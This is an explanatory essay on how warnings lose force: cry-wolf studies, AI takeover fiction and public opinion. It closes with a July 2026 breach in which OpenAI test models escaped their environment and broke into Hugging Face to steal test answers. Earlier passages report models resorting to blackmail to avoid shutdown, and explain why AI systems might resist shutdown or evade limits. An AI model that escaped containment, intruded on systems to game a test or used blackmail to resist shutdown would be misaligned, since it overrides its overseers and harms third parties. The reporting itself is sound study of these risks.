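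Their "Cassandra coefficient" has four parts, covering the warning, the decision-makers, the person giving the warning and the critics. The Washington Times (2017) counts 24 factors in all, which users combine to score each part as high, medium, low or absent. Garber (2017) explains in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* that there is no formula, so users must rely on judgement.

In a video for Big Think, Clarke says that the person giving the warning matters most. A true Cassandra, in his view, is a recognised expert who works from data and typically has never predicted a disaster before. Clarke takes a warning more seriously if critics attack the warner's character or method but never show that the data are wrong. According to MIT News, he told an audience at MIT that genuine warners hand over their data and invite other experts to prove them wrong.

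Many of the other factors explain why people ignore a warning, not whether it is true. For example, decision-makers tend to dismiss anything that has never happened before. Clarke says people giggle at the idea of an asteroid destroying a city, partly because they have seen Bruce Willis blow up an asteroid in a film. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how people discount warnings. They would also giggle at a warning about dragons, so their laughter isn't evidence of whether the risk from asteroids is real.

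Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a blogger who picks shares for a living, applied the book's test for warnings to the case of Bernard Madoff, whose investment fund turned out to be an enormous fraud. The warner scored high, the decision-makers moderate, and both the warning and the critics low. The reviewer would have given the case fairly low priority, although it is one of the book's success stories. The reviewer is equally unimpressed by the book's example of someone who foresaw Citigroup's troubles, because thousands of competent people warn about individual companies and most of those warnings are not worth following.

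Requiring data is a better test of a warning than the full list of 24 factors. It distinguishes between Whitney's two famous calls. Anyone could check her 2007 reading of Citigroup's accounts, but when Bloomberg obtained her firm's report on state finances in 2011, it found that the report did not contain the default figures she had given on television. Rajan's warning also passes, because he showed his audience charts suggesting that banks had become no safer. Summers replied by attacking the premise.

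*Warnings* also applies the test to people whose predictions had not yet come true. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who argues that a machine much smarter than people would probably wipe them out. In an article based on the book, Clarke and Eddy ask whether he is "a modern-day Cassandra" and leave the question open. Clarke went further in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, where he summed up the book's future cases, including AI, by saying that the experts giving the warnings were "very likely to be right".

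The test hardly supports so much confidence about Yudkowsky. In 2017 his argument was about machines that did not exist yet, so other experts had no data to check. He told Clarke and Eddy that superintelligence could be five, forty or sixty years away, which would not have satisfied Bezemer. Ben Garfinkel noted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that around the turn of the century a young Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to threaten human extinction, probably by 2010. Garfinkel later wrote that he should either have dropped his claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly. A failed forecast from someone's early twenties is weak evidence about their views two decades later. None of this makes Yudkowsky's argument about AI wrong, but people have to judge the argument itself rather than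 rely on his record.

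## Do repeated warnings lose their force before the disaster comes?

A regulator who has read 149 letters warning of bank failures that never happened will probably be less alarmed by the next one. This is called the false-alarm effect, or the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy.

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied whether warnings lose their force after false alarms in experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In the simplest, volunteers waited several minutes for an electric shock. The experimenter then cancelled it and later threatened them with another. Breznitz tracked their fear with measures such as heart rate and found that they reacted less strongly to the second threat. He later varied the timing of the warnings and the stated probability of a shock, and tried to restore the warnings' credibility by explaining why the first alarm had been false.

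The volunteers had good reason to relax, since the person threatening them had just shown that a threat might not be carried out. Breznitz also mainly measured fear, which doesn't always match what people do. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes repeated false evacuation alarms in Carnation, a small town in Washington State. Each time, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site and found nobody following. One resident said another alarm would still give her a rush of panic, but she would now wait to find out whether it was real before acting.

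A single false alarm usually does little harm if people understand why it happened, but repeated false alarms are more of a problem, according to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a University College London briefing note (Mackie, 2023).

### Three warnings in four

Tornado warnings in the United States are useful for studying whether repeated warnings lose their force, because about three in four are false alarms and the National Weather Service keeps a record of them. A warning counts as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect.

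Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the local false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, after allowing for other differences, such as tornado strength. But Simmons and Sutter had no data on what people did when they heard the warnings, so they could only infer that fewer people had acted on them in places with more false alarms.

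Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 residents by telephone within a month of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have done anything in response. The results imply that when a county's false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any action were about 18 percent lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39 percent lower.

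Yet the same people had little idea how often their local warnings were false alarms. Almost two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale that went up to 10, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. People's perception of the false alarm rate did not predict how they responded to warnings.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the actual rate of false tornado warnings where people lived was unrelated to whether they reported taking action after a warning. The study surveyed 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States online in 2016. On average, respondents guessed that 39 percent of local warnings were false, but the true figure was about 87 percent. About 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. Their guesses were also unrelated to the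 actual rate. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report having acted.

### Why the tornado studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between actual and perceived false alarm rates. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a threat that had not developed as predicted, 35 percent described an alert given without good reason, and 7 percent described a siren test or malfunction. Someone who thinks forecasters had good reason to worry may not count the warning as false. This could explain why people's estimates are so low and why they are a poor guide to the official record.

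People could still react to false alarms without keeping count. Someone who has gone down to the basement five times for nothing may be slower the sixth time, even if they would tell an interviewer that the warnings are usually right. That would reconcile the first two studies. People who follow warnings closely may notice more of the failures and be readier to take shelter, which could explain the odd result in the third.

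But this does not explain why the actual rate predicted behaviour in one survey and not in the other. The Lim surveys should have been large enough to detect an effect as big as Trainor's. Their participants may have been recalling warnings from long before, whereas Trainor's had heard theirs within the past month. Trainor's result could also have come from some other difference between places, such as how local broadcasters delivered warnings. The 804 participants came from only 17 places, and everyone interviewed after the same event had the same local false-alarm rate. Trainor's survey also had a low response rate, with only 11 percent of the sampled households taking part.

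People's predictions of their own behavior are even weaker evidence, because they can say they will heed a warning and then ignore it. In the Lim surveys, 58 percent agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38 percent said they would second-guess it. The casualty figures suggest that false alarms do some harm, though probably much less than in the fable, where everyone stops coming.

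Forecasters have acted as if repeated warnings do lose their force. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they have raised the threshold for issuing a warning. This means fewer false alarms, but also more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the gains and losses from this kind of change roughly cancel out.

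### Two evacuations for nothing

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered people to leave the coast for Hurricane Bertha in July and again for Hurricane Fran in September. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter sent interviewers to shops in two coastal towns. In *Crying Wolf*, an online talk about the results, Dow (1998) reported that 42 percent of those interviewed had left for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran.

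The rise does not rule out a false-alarm effect. Fran was the stronger storm, and even more people might have left if Bertha had not missed. The reasons people gave are more informative. For the next hurricane, 21 percent said they would stay, but only a few of them mentioned earlier false alarms. Most thought their homes were safe, and 81 percent of this group had also stayed for both storms in 1996.

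Dow concluded that crying wolf played only a minor role in people's decisions, but that officials had lost credibility. Only 6 to 8 percent of people named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15 to 18 percent for the Weather Channel. Among those who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2 percent mentioned official orders. Without a survey from before Bertha, it is hard to tell how much of this distrust was new. Still, people may stop trusting whoever issues the warnings but continue to take hurricanes seriously.

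### Giving the odds

A sensible warning system will raise many false alarms if missing a disaster is much worse than preparing for one. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played a game with this structure, managing a company that salted a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and the penalty for not salting on a freezing night was $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent.

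*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc 2014), the dissertation behind the paper, gives the details. The analysis included 354 students. A computer advised all of them except a comparison group, which saw only the temperature forecast. When the computer followed the 20 percent rule, which gave the best possible advice, it recommended salt on 45 of the 60 nights. The temperature stayed above freezing on 29 of those nights, so 64 percent of the recommendations were false alarms.

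Other students got advice with a different threshold. With a 10 percent threshold, the false-alarm rate rose to 68 percent, and students trusted the advice less, followed it less and made worse decisions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers' claim that this was the first controlled evidence of a cry-wolf effect on weather decisions. With a 40 percent threshold, the false-alarm rate fell to 53 percent and trust was slightly higher, but students were no more likely to salt when told to than people who had received no advice. At that threshold, the computer advised against salt on many nights when salting was worthwhile.

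Telling students the probability of freezing along with the advice cut the expected cost of their decisions by about $50 a night, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 68 to 64 percent saved about $37. Adding the probability also raised trust from 2.5 to 2.7 on a six-point scale. These were psychology students playing for a few dollars, so the result may not apply to a family deciding whether to leave home. But it makes sense that people would lose less trust after a night without ice if they had been told the chance was 30 percent than if they had simply been told to salt the roads.

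### The pandemic people remembered as hype

On 11 June 2009 the WHO declared swine flu, a new strain of influenza, a pandemic. In July, England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, gave 65,000 British deaths as a worst case, but an official review later counted 457. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated fewer than one person in ten.

In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and causing "unjustified scares and fears". It also criticised them for secrecy about experts' possible links to drug companies. A review committee set up by the WHO reported in 2011 that it found no evidence of commercial influence on the decisions, though it too criticised the secrecy.

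The declaration was not strictly a false alarm, because the WHO's scale measured how far a virus had spread, and this one had spread around the world. Researchers later estimated that the virus killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, many times the number confirmed by laboratories. But many people had taken "pandemic" to mean a catastrophe and judged the warning by that standard.

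The clearest evidence of lasting damage comes from France. In national health surveys, the share of people with an unfavourable view of vaccination rose from about 10 percent in 2005 to 38 percent in 2010. Fewer people at high risk from influenza got their yearly vaccine afterwards. However, the French had also argued about the safety of a new vaccine and how the government ran its campaign, so much of the damage may have been distrust of vaccines rather than of warnings. France later vaccinated about nine in ten adults against COVID-19, partly by requiring a health pass for cafés and long-distance trains.

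None of this shows whether people who thought the 2009 pandemic had been exaggerated paid less attention to the first reports of COVID-19. Finding out would require following the same people for more than a decade. The evidence of complacency among governments, including Britain's, is stronger.

### Warnings with no date

Tornado warnings usually expire within an hour, after which anyone can see whether they were right. The 2002 *Times-Picayune* series warned that a major hurricane would devastate New Orleans but gave no date, so a quiet summer could not prove it wrong. People may still get tired of undated warnings like this one.

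Years without a disaster should still lower people's confidence in a warning, but how much depends on the probability it gave. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that a warning is right and that there is no danger at all. If the warning puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent a year, 20 quiet years should lower that person's confidence in it only from 50 to 45 percent. If the chance is 10 percent a year, their confidence should fall to 11 percent. People cannot do this calculation for a warning without a date or a probability, so they have to judge it by how long they have been hearing it.

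A warning that gives no date for the harm can take decades to judge. Mazur, the social scientist who links opposition to technology with the amount of news coverage, reviewed 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects such as the pesticide DDT, fluoride in water and the contraceptive pill. He had 30 to 50 years of hindsight to help him separate the true warnings from the false alarms, but the officials who first heard them had to respond without it.

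People can also attach dates to undated warnings as they repeat them. In 2018 the UN's climate panel reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions to about 45 percent below 2010 levels by 2030. Headlines turned this into "12 years" to save the planet. The panel had given a timetable for cutting emissions, but someone who remembers only the headline may expect a catastrophe in 2030 and conclude that scientists were wrong if none happens.

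Most of the well-known warnings about AI give no date, and Yudkowsky's range of five to sixty years for superintelligence is almost as vague. The warnings also mostly concern machines more capable than any that existed when the warning was given, so years without a disaster before such machines arrive are little evidence that the machines will be safe.

Some AI warnings do have dates. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and, in one of two endings, wipes out humanity a few years later. Kokotajlo's own median forecast had already moved to 2028 by the time it came out. People who know only the title may judge the warning false if 2027 passes without a catastrophe. Other warnings are tied to a product. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, because of concerns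 about misuse. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI had presented the delay as a precaution, but it looks enough like a false alarm that critics who say AI companies cry wolf can cite it.

### Tired or unconvinced

People can also get tired of warnings they still believe. Mental health experts in Florida use the term "hurricane fatigue" for the stress and emotional exhaustion of repeated threats, which they say leads some residents to ignore evacuation orders (WKMG's *Hurricane fatigue* (2026)). This is a clinical observation, not a study result. The same could happen with undated warnings, because a threat can wear people out without ever being disproved. Explaining past false alarms would not help someone who is exhausted rather than sceptical.

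Few researchers have directly studied whether people tire of catastrophe messages about climate change, and apparently none have followed people through repeated warnings about AI. In the largest recent experiment on climate messages, published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested 11 approaches on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message about the consequences of climate change increased people's willingness to share information on social media the most, but it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that paid for planting trees. Each person took part only once, so the drop in effort can't be fatigue from repetition. To measure such fatigue, researchers would have to send some people many warnings over several months and others only a few, then compare how the two groups responded to a new one.

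## What have decades of AI takeover fiction and warnings left in people's minds?

Audiences knew the story of machines turning on their makers long before AI researchers began to warn about it. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot". In the play, a factory makes artificial workers, a scientist gives some of them more human feelings, and the robots rise up and kill every human but one. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report based on workshops with more than 150 experts, treats Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as the model for such stories.

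### The machine that fights back

In later films the rebel is usually a computer. HAL, which runs a spacecraft in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills four of the five astronauts on board after two of them discuss disconnecting it. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States hands control of its nuclear weapons to a computer called Colossus. It discovers a Soviet counterpart, launches missiles when the two governments cut the link between the computers, and eventually takes over the world. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with robots. In each film, people build a machine to serve them, but it pursues its own aims and fights back when they try to stop it.

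In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer isn't hostile, but it cannot tell the game from the real thing and keeps trying to win by working out the launch codes. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber warfare, President Reagan saw the film that June and asked his most senior general whether someone could really break in like that. The general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on protecting government computers. The film influenced policy, but Reagan had been worried about the hacker rather than the computer.

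*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) sorts 300 fictional and non-fictional works into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope AI will let them live much longer but fear losing their identity, and they hope to be free of work but fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will then stop needing one another. The takeover plot belongs to the fourth pair, in which people want AI to give them power over others but fear it will turn against them. Colossus, Skynet and the computer in *WarGames* fit this pair well, since all three start out as part of a country's defences.

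### How well the plot fits the research

AI researchers arrive at a similar story by argument. A capable system is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, if it has plenty of money and computing power, and if nobody changes the goal. It might therefore resist shutdown and evade limits on what it can do, even though nobody designed it to. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21 percent of the AI experts who took part had heard of the term.

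Many people who warn about AI dislike comparisons with *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk. Yudkowsky complained in 2018 that journalists put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first film it decides that all people are a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators panic and try to pull the plug. HAL turns on the crew because shutting it down would put the mission at risk. Skynet and HAL are both fair illustrations of instrumental convergence. Hatred does appear in other stories, such as *The Matrix*, where an agent of the machines calls humanity a plague.

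Some laboratory results have also begun to resemble AI takeover fiction. *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025) describes experiments in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being turned off. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, sees a sense of self-preservation in such results. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in humans and machines, suggests that the models may be playing a part learned from the many stories about rogue AI in their training text. If so, the fiction has influenced the models as well as the public. Mitchell adds that whether the models are playing a part might make no difference to the people affected.

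The films are more misleading about the role of consciousness. Skynet attacks after it becomes "self-aware", but Bengio says a system could threaten humanity without being self-aware. Academics sometimes confuse consciousness with danger too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar mental states.

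Robot bodies are misleading too. The Royal Society explains that film and television need bodies on screen, and the easiest way to put an AI into a human drama is to give it human form. A real system could do great harm over a network without a body. Films also need a fair fight, because there would be little story if people had no chance. skluug accepts this objection to the films and concludes that the real risk may be "worse than Terminator".

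The pace of events may matter more than any of this. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a slower disaster in which society gradually hands its decisions to systems that pursue the wrong goals, until people can no longer take back control. That disaster would have no single moment when a machine wakes up, so anyone waiting for one would be looking for the wrong sign. Others reject the whole argument. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang told Stone that people who fear a takeover imagine AI behaving like a Silicon Valley start-up, pursuing growth at all costs.

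### The warnings since 2014

One of the first prominent warnings was a response to the film *Transcendence*, a thriller about a man who uploads his mind to a computer. In *The Independent* on 1 May 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was tempting but would be a mistake. That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how such machines might escape human control, and in the autumn Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat".

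In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. More warnings followed in 2025. *AI 2027* appeared in April, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September. In October a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Soares was still presenting the book's argument in March 2026.

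### What people remember

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 adults in Britain to find out how many recognised each of the eight hopes and fears. The uprising story was the third most recognised, at 44 percent, behind the fear of becoming obsolete and the hope of an easier life. It concerned 45 percent of people and excited 7 percent, while 30 percent thought it likely to come true and 16 percent thought it unlikely.

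These figures probably overstate belief in the film plot. The survey described the uprising as "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which someone could accept without expecting a rebellion. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned a work of fiction, and only two of those named *The Terminator*. People may well have got the idea of robots from films without thinking of a particular one, as we would expect from cultural priming.

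*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American survey of about 1,200 people, asked about a concern closer to the films, that robots will become sentient. On a scale from 1 to 7, this concern averaged 4.42, well below concern about AI influencing elections (5.34) and slightly below concern about jobs. Answers varied widely, with 22 percent of people extremely concerned about sentient robots and 12 percent not concerned at all.

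### Does AI fiction change minds?

The best-known experiment on AI fiction is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and the campaigners' opponents accuse them of using Hollywood to frighten people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested that accusation in a 2018 study, which they described in Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards.

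Neither the order of the questions nor the phrase "killer robots" made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more opposed if they had just been asked about films. Young and Carpenter randomised this reminder of films, which seems to have affected only people who already knew plenty of these stories. They did not randomise how much science fiction people had seen, so fans may differ from other people in other ways.

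A survey of 379 older adults (average age 66), published in 2016 by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, found that those who remembered more robots from films and other media were less anxious about robots. Those who recalled human-like or sympathetic robots also had more positive attitudes toward robots. A lifetime of science fiction includes friendly robots like R2-D2 as well as threatening ones like the Terminator. The survey cannot show that the films reduced anxiety, since people who like robots may remember them better. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and their participants were mostly judging machines they had never used.

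Films often make AI both autonomous and sentient, but more recent experiments separate the effects of the two traits. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) gave people descriptions of an AI system as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy made the system seem more threatening than sentience did. The public therefore seems closer to Bengio's concern about autonomy than to the story of a machine becoming self-aware in *The Terminator*. However, people who read that a system was sentient also tended to assume it was autonomous, so a film about a conscious machine could still frighten them by suggesting autonomy.

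*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human-like wording affects people's views of AI. Some participants read that nobody understands how AI models "think", and others read about the "mechanisms" behind them. The wording made little or no difference. A further 97 people read three articles on catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. But the results were inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about humans losing control of AI, as happens in takeover stories.

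Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026 produced a larger shift. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate rose from about 51 to 57 percent. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This difference between newcomers and experts is more interesting than the size of the overall change, which means little for the wider public because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction risk and one of the researchers was the speaker.

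Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, found a similar pattern on subjects unrelated to AI takeover. An AI system helped people write a story about how cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites would affect their own lives. Writing their own story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same subject, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations for both subjects. Support for protective policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. The effects tended to be larger among people who knew less about the subject.

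Young and Carpenter found what looks like the opposite, an effect among people who knew the most science fiction. The two results are compatible if a new argument works best on people who have not heard it, while a brief reminder works only on people who already know the story. Nearly everyone has some idea of the takeover plot, so another film about killer robots may teach them little. A story about an unfamiliar kind of failure might have more effect. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) supports this and suggests that fiction can broaden what people look for as well as narrow it. People who read invented stories about medical AI named a wider range of possible harms than people who had not, and those who also discussed the stories named the widest range.

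### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Critics of takeover warnings often argue that they distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Several of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* took this view and traced the dominant stories about AI to science fiction.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either extinction from AI, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Those headlines did not consistently lower concern about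 present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the larger third experiment found no such drop. A person can worry about both at once, but a legislature has limited time for hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and notes that the effect on institutions remains an open question.

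Warning of extinction is nevertheless a weak way to rally people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last of the six themes. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign groups and wanted to know what would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Their method ranks messages only against each other, so messages about existential risk may still persuade some people.

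Trippenbach and colleagues partly blame the films, which they think make a takeover seem to belong with "superhero villains" rather than serious policy. They did not test this. Their other explanations, such as people's reluctance to think about death, would account for the same ranking even without films like *The Terminator*.

### What people predicted before July 2026

The Effective Altruism Forum essay on the lessons of Three Mile Island predicted that fiction would help people take a real AI accident seriously. Its author was interested in "warning shots", in which an AI system does visible and significant damage short of catastrophe. The author proposed releasing realistic fiction about an AI takeover before one happened, perhaps as an episode of *Black Mirror*, and expected distrust of big technology companies to add to the alarm. The author also admitted that a single accident was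 fairly weak evidence.

Others expected people to discount the warnings because the story was familiar. Columnists had been dismissing them as science fiction for years. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* answers Bostrom in its headline with "science fiction, not reality". The column presents Bostrom as expecting machines to be hostile and mocks his example of a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips, though the point of the example is that the machine isn't hostile to anyone. The Wire's *Thinking intelligently about machine intelligence* likewise treats fear of a takeover as crude thinking of the sort found in *2001* and *The Terminator*. Even Hoes, announcing a study that found the warnings did not distract people, called them "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, objected to the phrase.

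A law article from Santa Clara University argues instead that science fiction has made people too afraid. It argues that decades of films about murderous computers encourage audiences to view AI negatively, which may distort policy. A legal moratorium on advanced AI could be hard to lift because people tend to stick with existing arrangements, and a licensing system could hold back innovation. The article concludes that policymakers should account for the influence of science fiction before making decisions about AI.

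The law article and the forum essay disagree about whether more fear would be good, but both predict that fiction will increase it. Young and Carpenter's results are evidence against that prediction among the general public, though officials may be different. When President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had recently watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain, and that if he had not already been worried, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. By Reed's account, Biden was worried before he saw the film, so this is weaker evidence than the story about Reagan and *WarGames*.

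*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that fiction can help people dismiss unfounded fears and can also lead them to consider fears that at first seem far-fetched. The effect could depend on how closely an incident matches the film people have in mind. The models that broke into Hugging Face had no bodies, showed no hatred, and were trying to get the answers to a test, so they were more like the computer in *WarGames* than Skynet.

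## Was the July 2026 Hugging Face breach read as a warning come true or as hype?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an AI agent, a program that works through many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The company did not yet know whose agent it was and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It also wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting".

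Hugging Face had called the breach a forecast come true before anyone mentioned OpenAI. The technology industry had predicted that attackers would start using AI agents. Readers compared the breach to films. Under the announcement, one commenter wrote "Literally the plot of terminator 2", and another thought the third film was closer, though these comments are undated and may have come after later news. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still covered the attack as a security story, noting that earlier attackers had used AI only for single tasks, such as writing phishing emails.

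The next day OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible and called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". The company had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. The models got out of the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to get them. The known damage was modest. They had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models.

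On 26 July, the Associated Press article *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) reported that "Skynet Day" was the new shorthand for 22 July 2026, after the computer in Cameron's film *The Terminator*. The date is odd, because the models had broken in more than a week earlier and OpenAI had disclosed the breach on 21 July. *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears*, in the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News, is a reprint of the AP article. The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, even gives 22 July as the date of the attack. The phrase is hard to find outside copies and summaries of the AP article, so the agency may have mostly created the shorthand rather than recorded existing usage.

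### Awe and vindication

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thanked OpenAI's team on X and called it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!" In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Klonick (2026) describes him as "gracious to the point of giddy". For people who reacted this way, the breach mainly showed how good AI had become.

Delangue also had a stake in how the breach was interpreted, because Hugging Face promotes open models, which anyone can download and run. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff used an open Chinese model instead. In a statement that OpenAI published with its own disclosure, Delangue said the incident proved what his company had long believed,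 that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

Others saw a warning come true. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against extinction risk, said the breach demonstrated the threat from superintelligent AI. Miotti compared the most advanced models to biological weapons and again called for an international ban on developing superintelligence. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, said he had told his colleagues to "remember this moment" as the first true AI safety incident. Kellman and Bahr called it "a told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned of an existential threat.

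Graham's claim is much easier to defend than Miotti's. Researchers had predicted that a capable system might evade limits in pursuit of a goal without being asked to, and these models did so outside a laboratory. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, who said the breach showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in a cyber operation. But the models were trying to get the answers to a test, and they did not threaten anyone's life. An argument from this breach to extinction needs further claims about how much more capable such systems will become and whether anyone will be able to stop them.

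### A door left open

Many security specialists were less impressed, and Klonick quotes two of them. Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, said that OpenAI had failed to contain models whose safeguards it had switched off. Jake Williams of IANS Research, another security firm, said that a model escaping its test environment could equally mean that someone had built the environment wrong. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* drew lessons "older than the headline", such as isolating any machine that runs untrusted code.

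Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that the system had followed its instructions. In his view, talk of an AI acting on its own deflected some criticism from the company.

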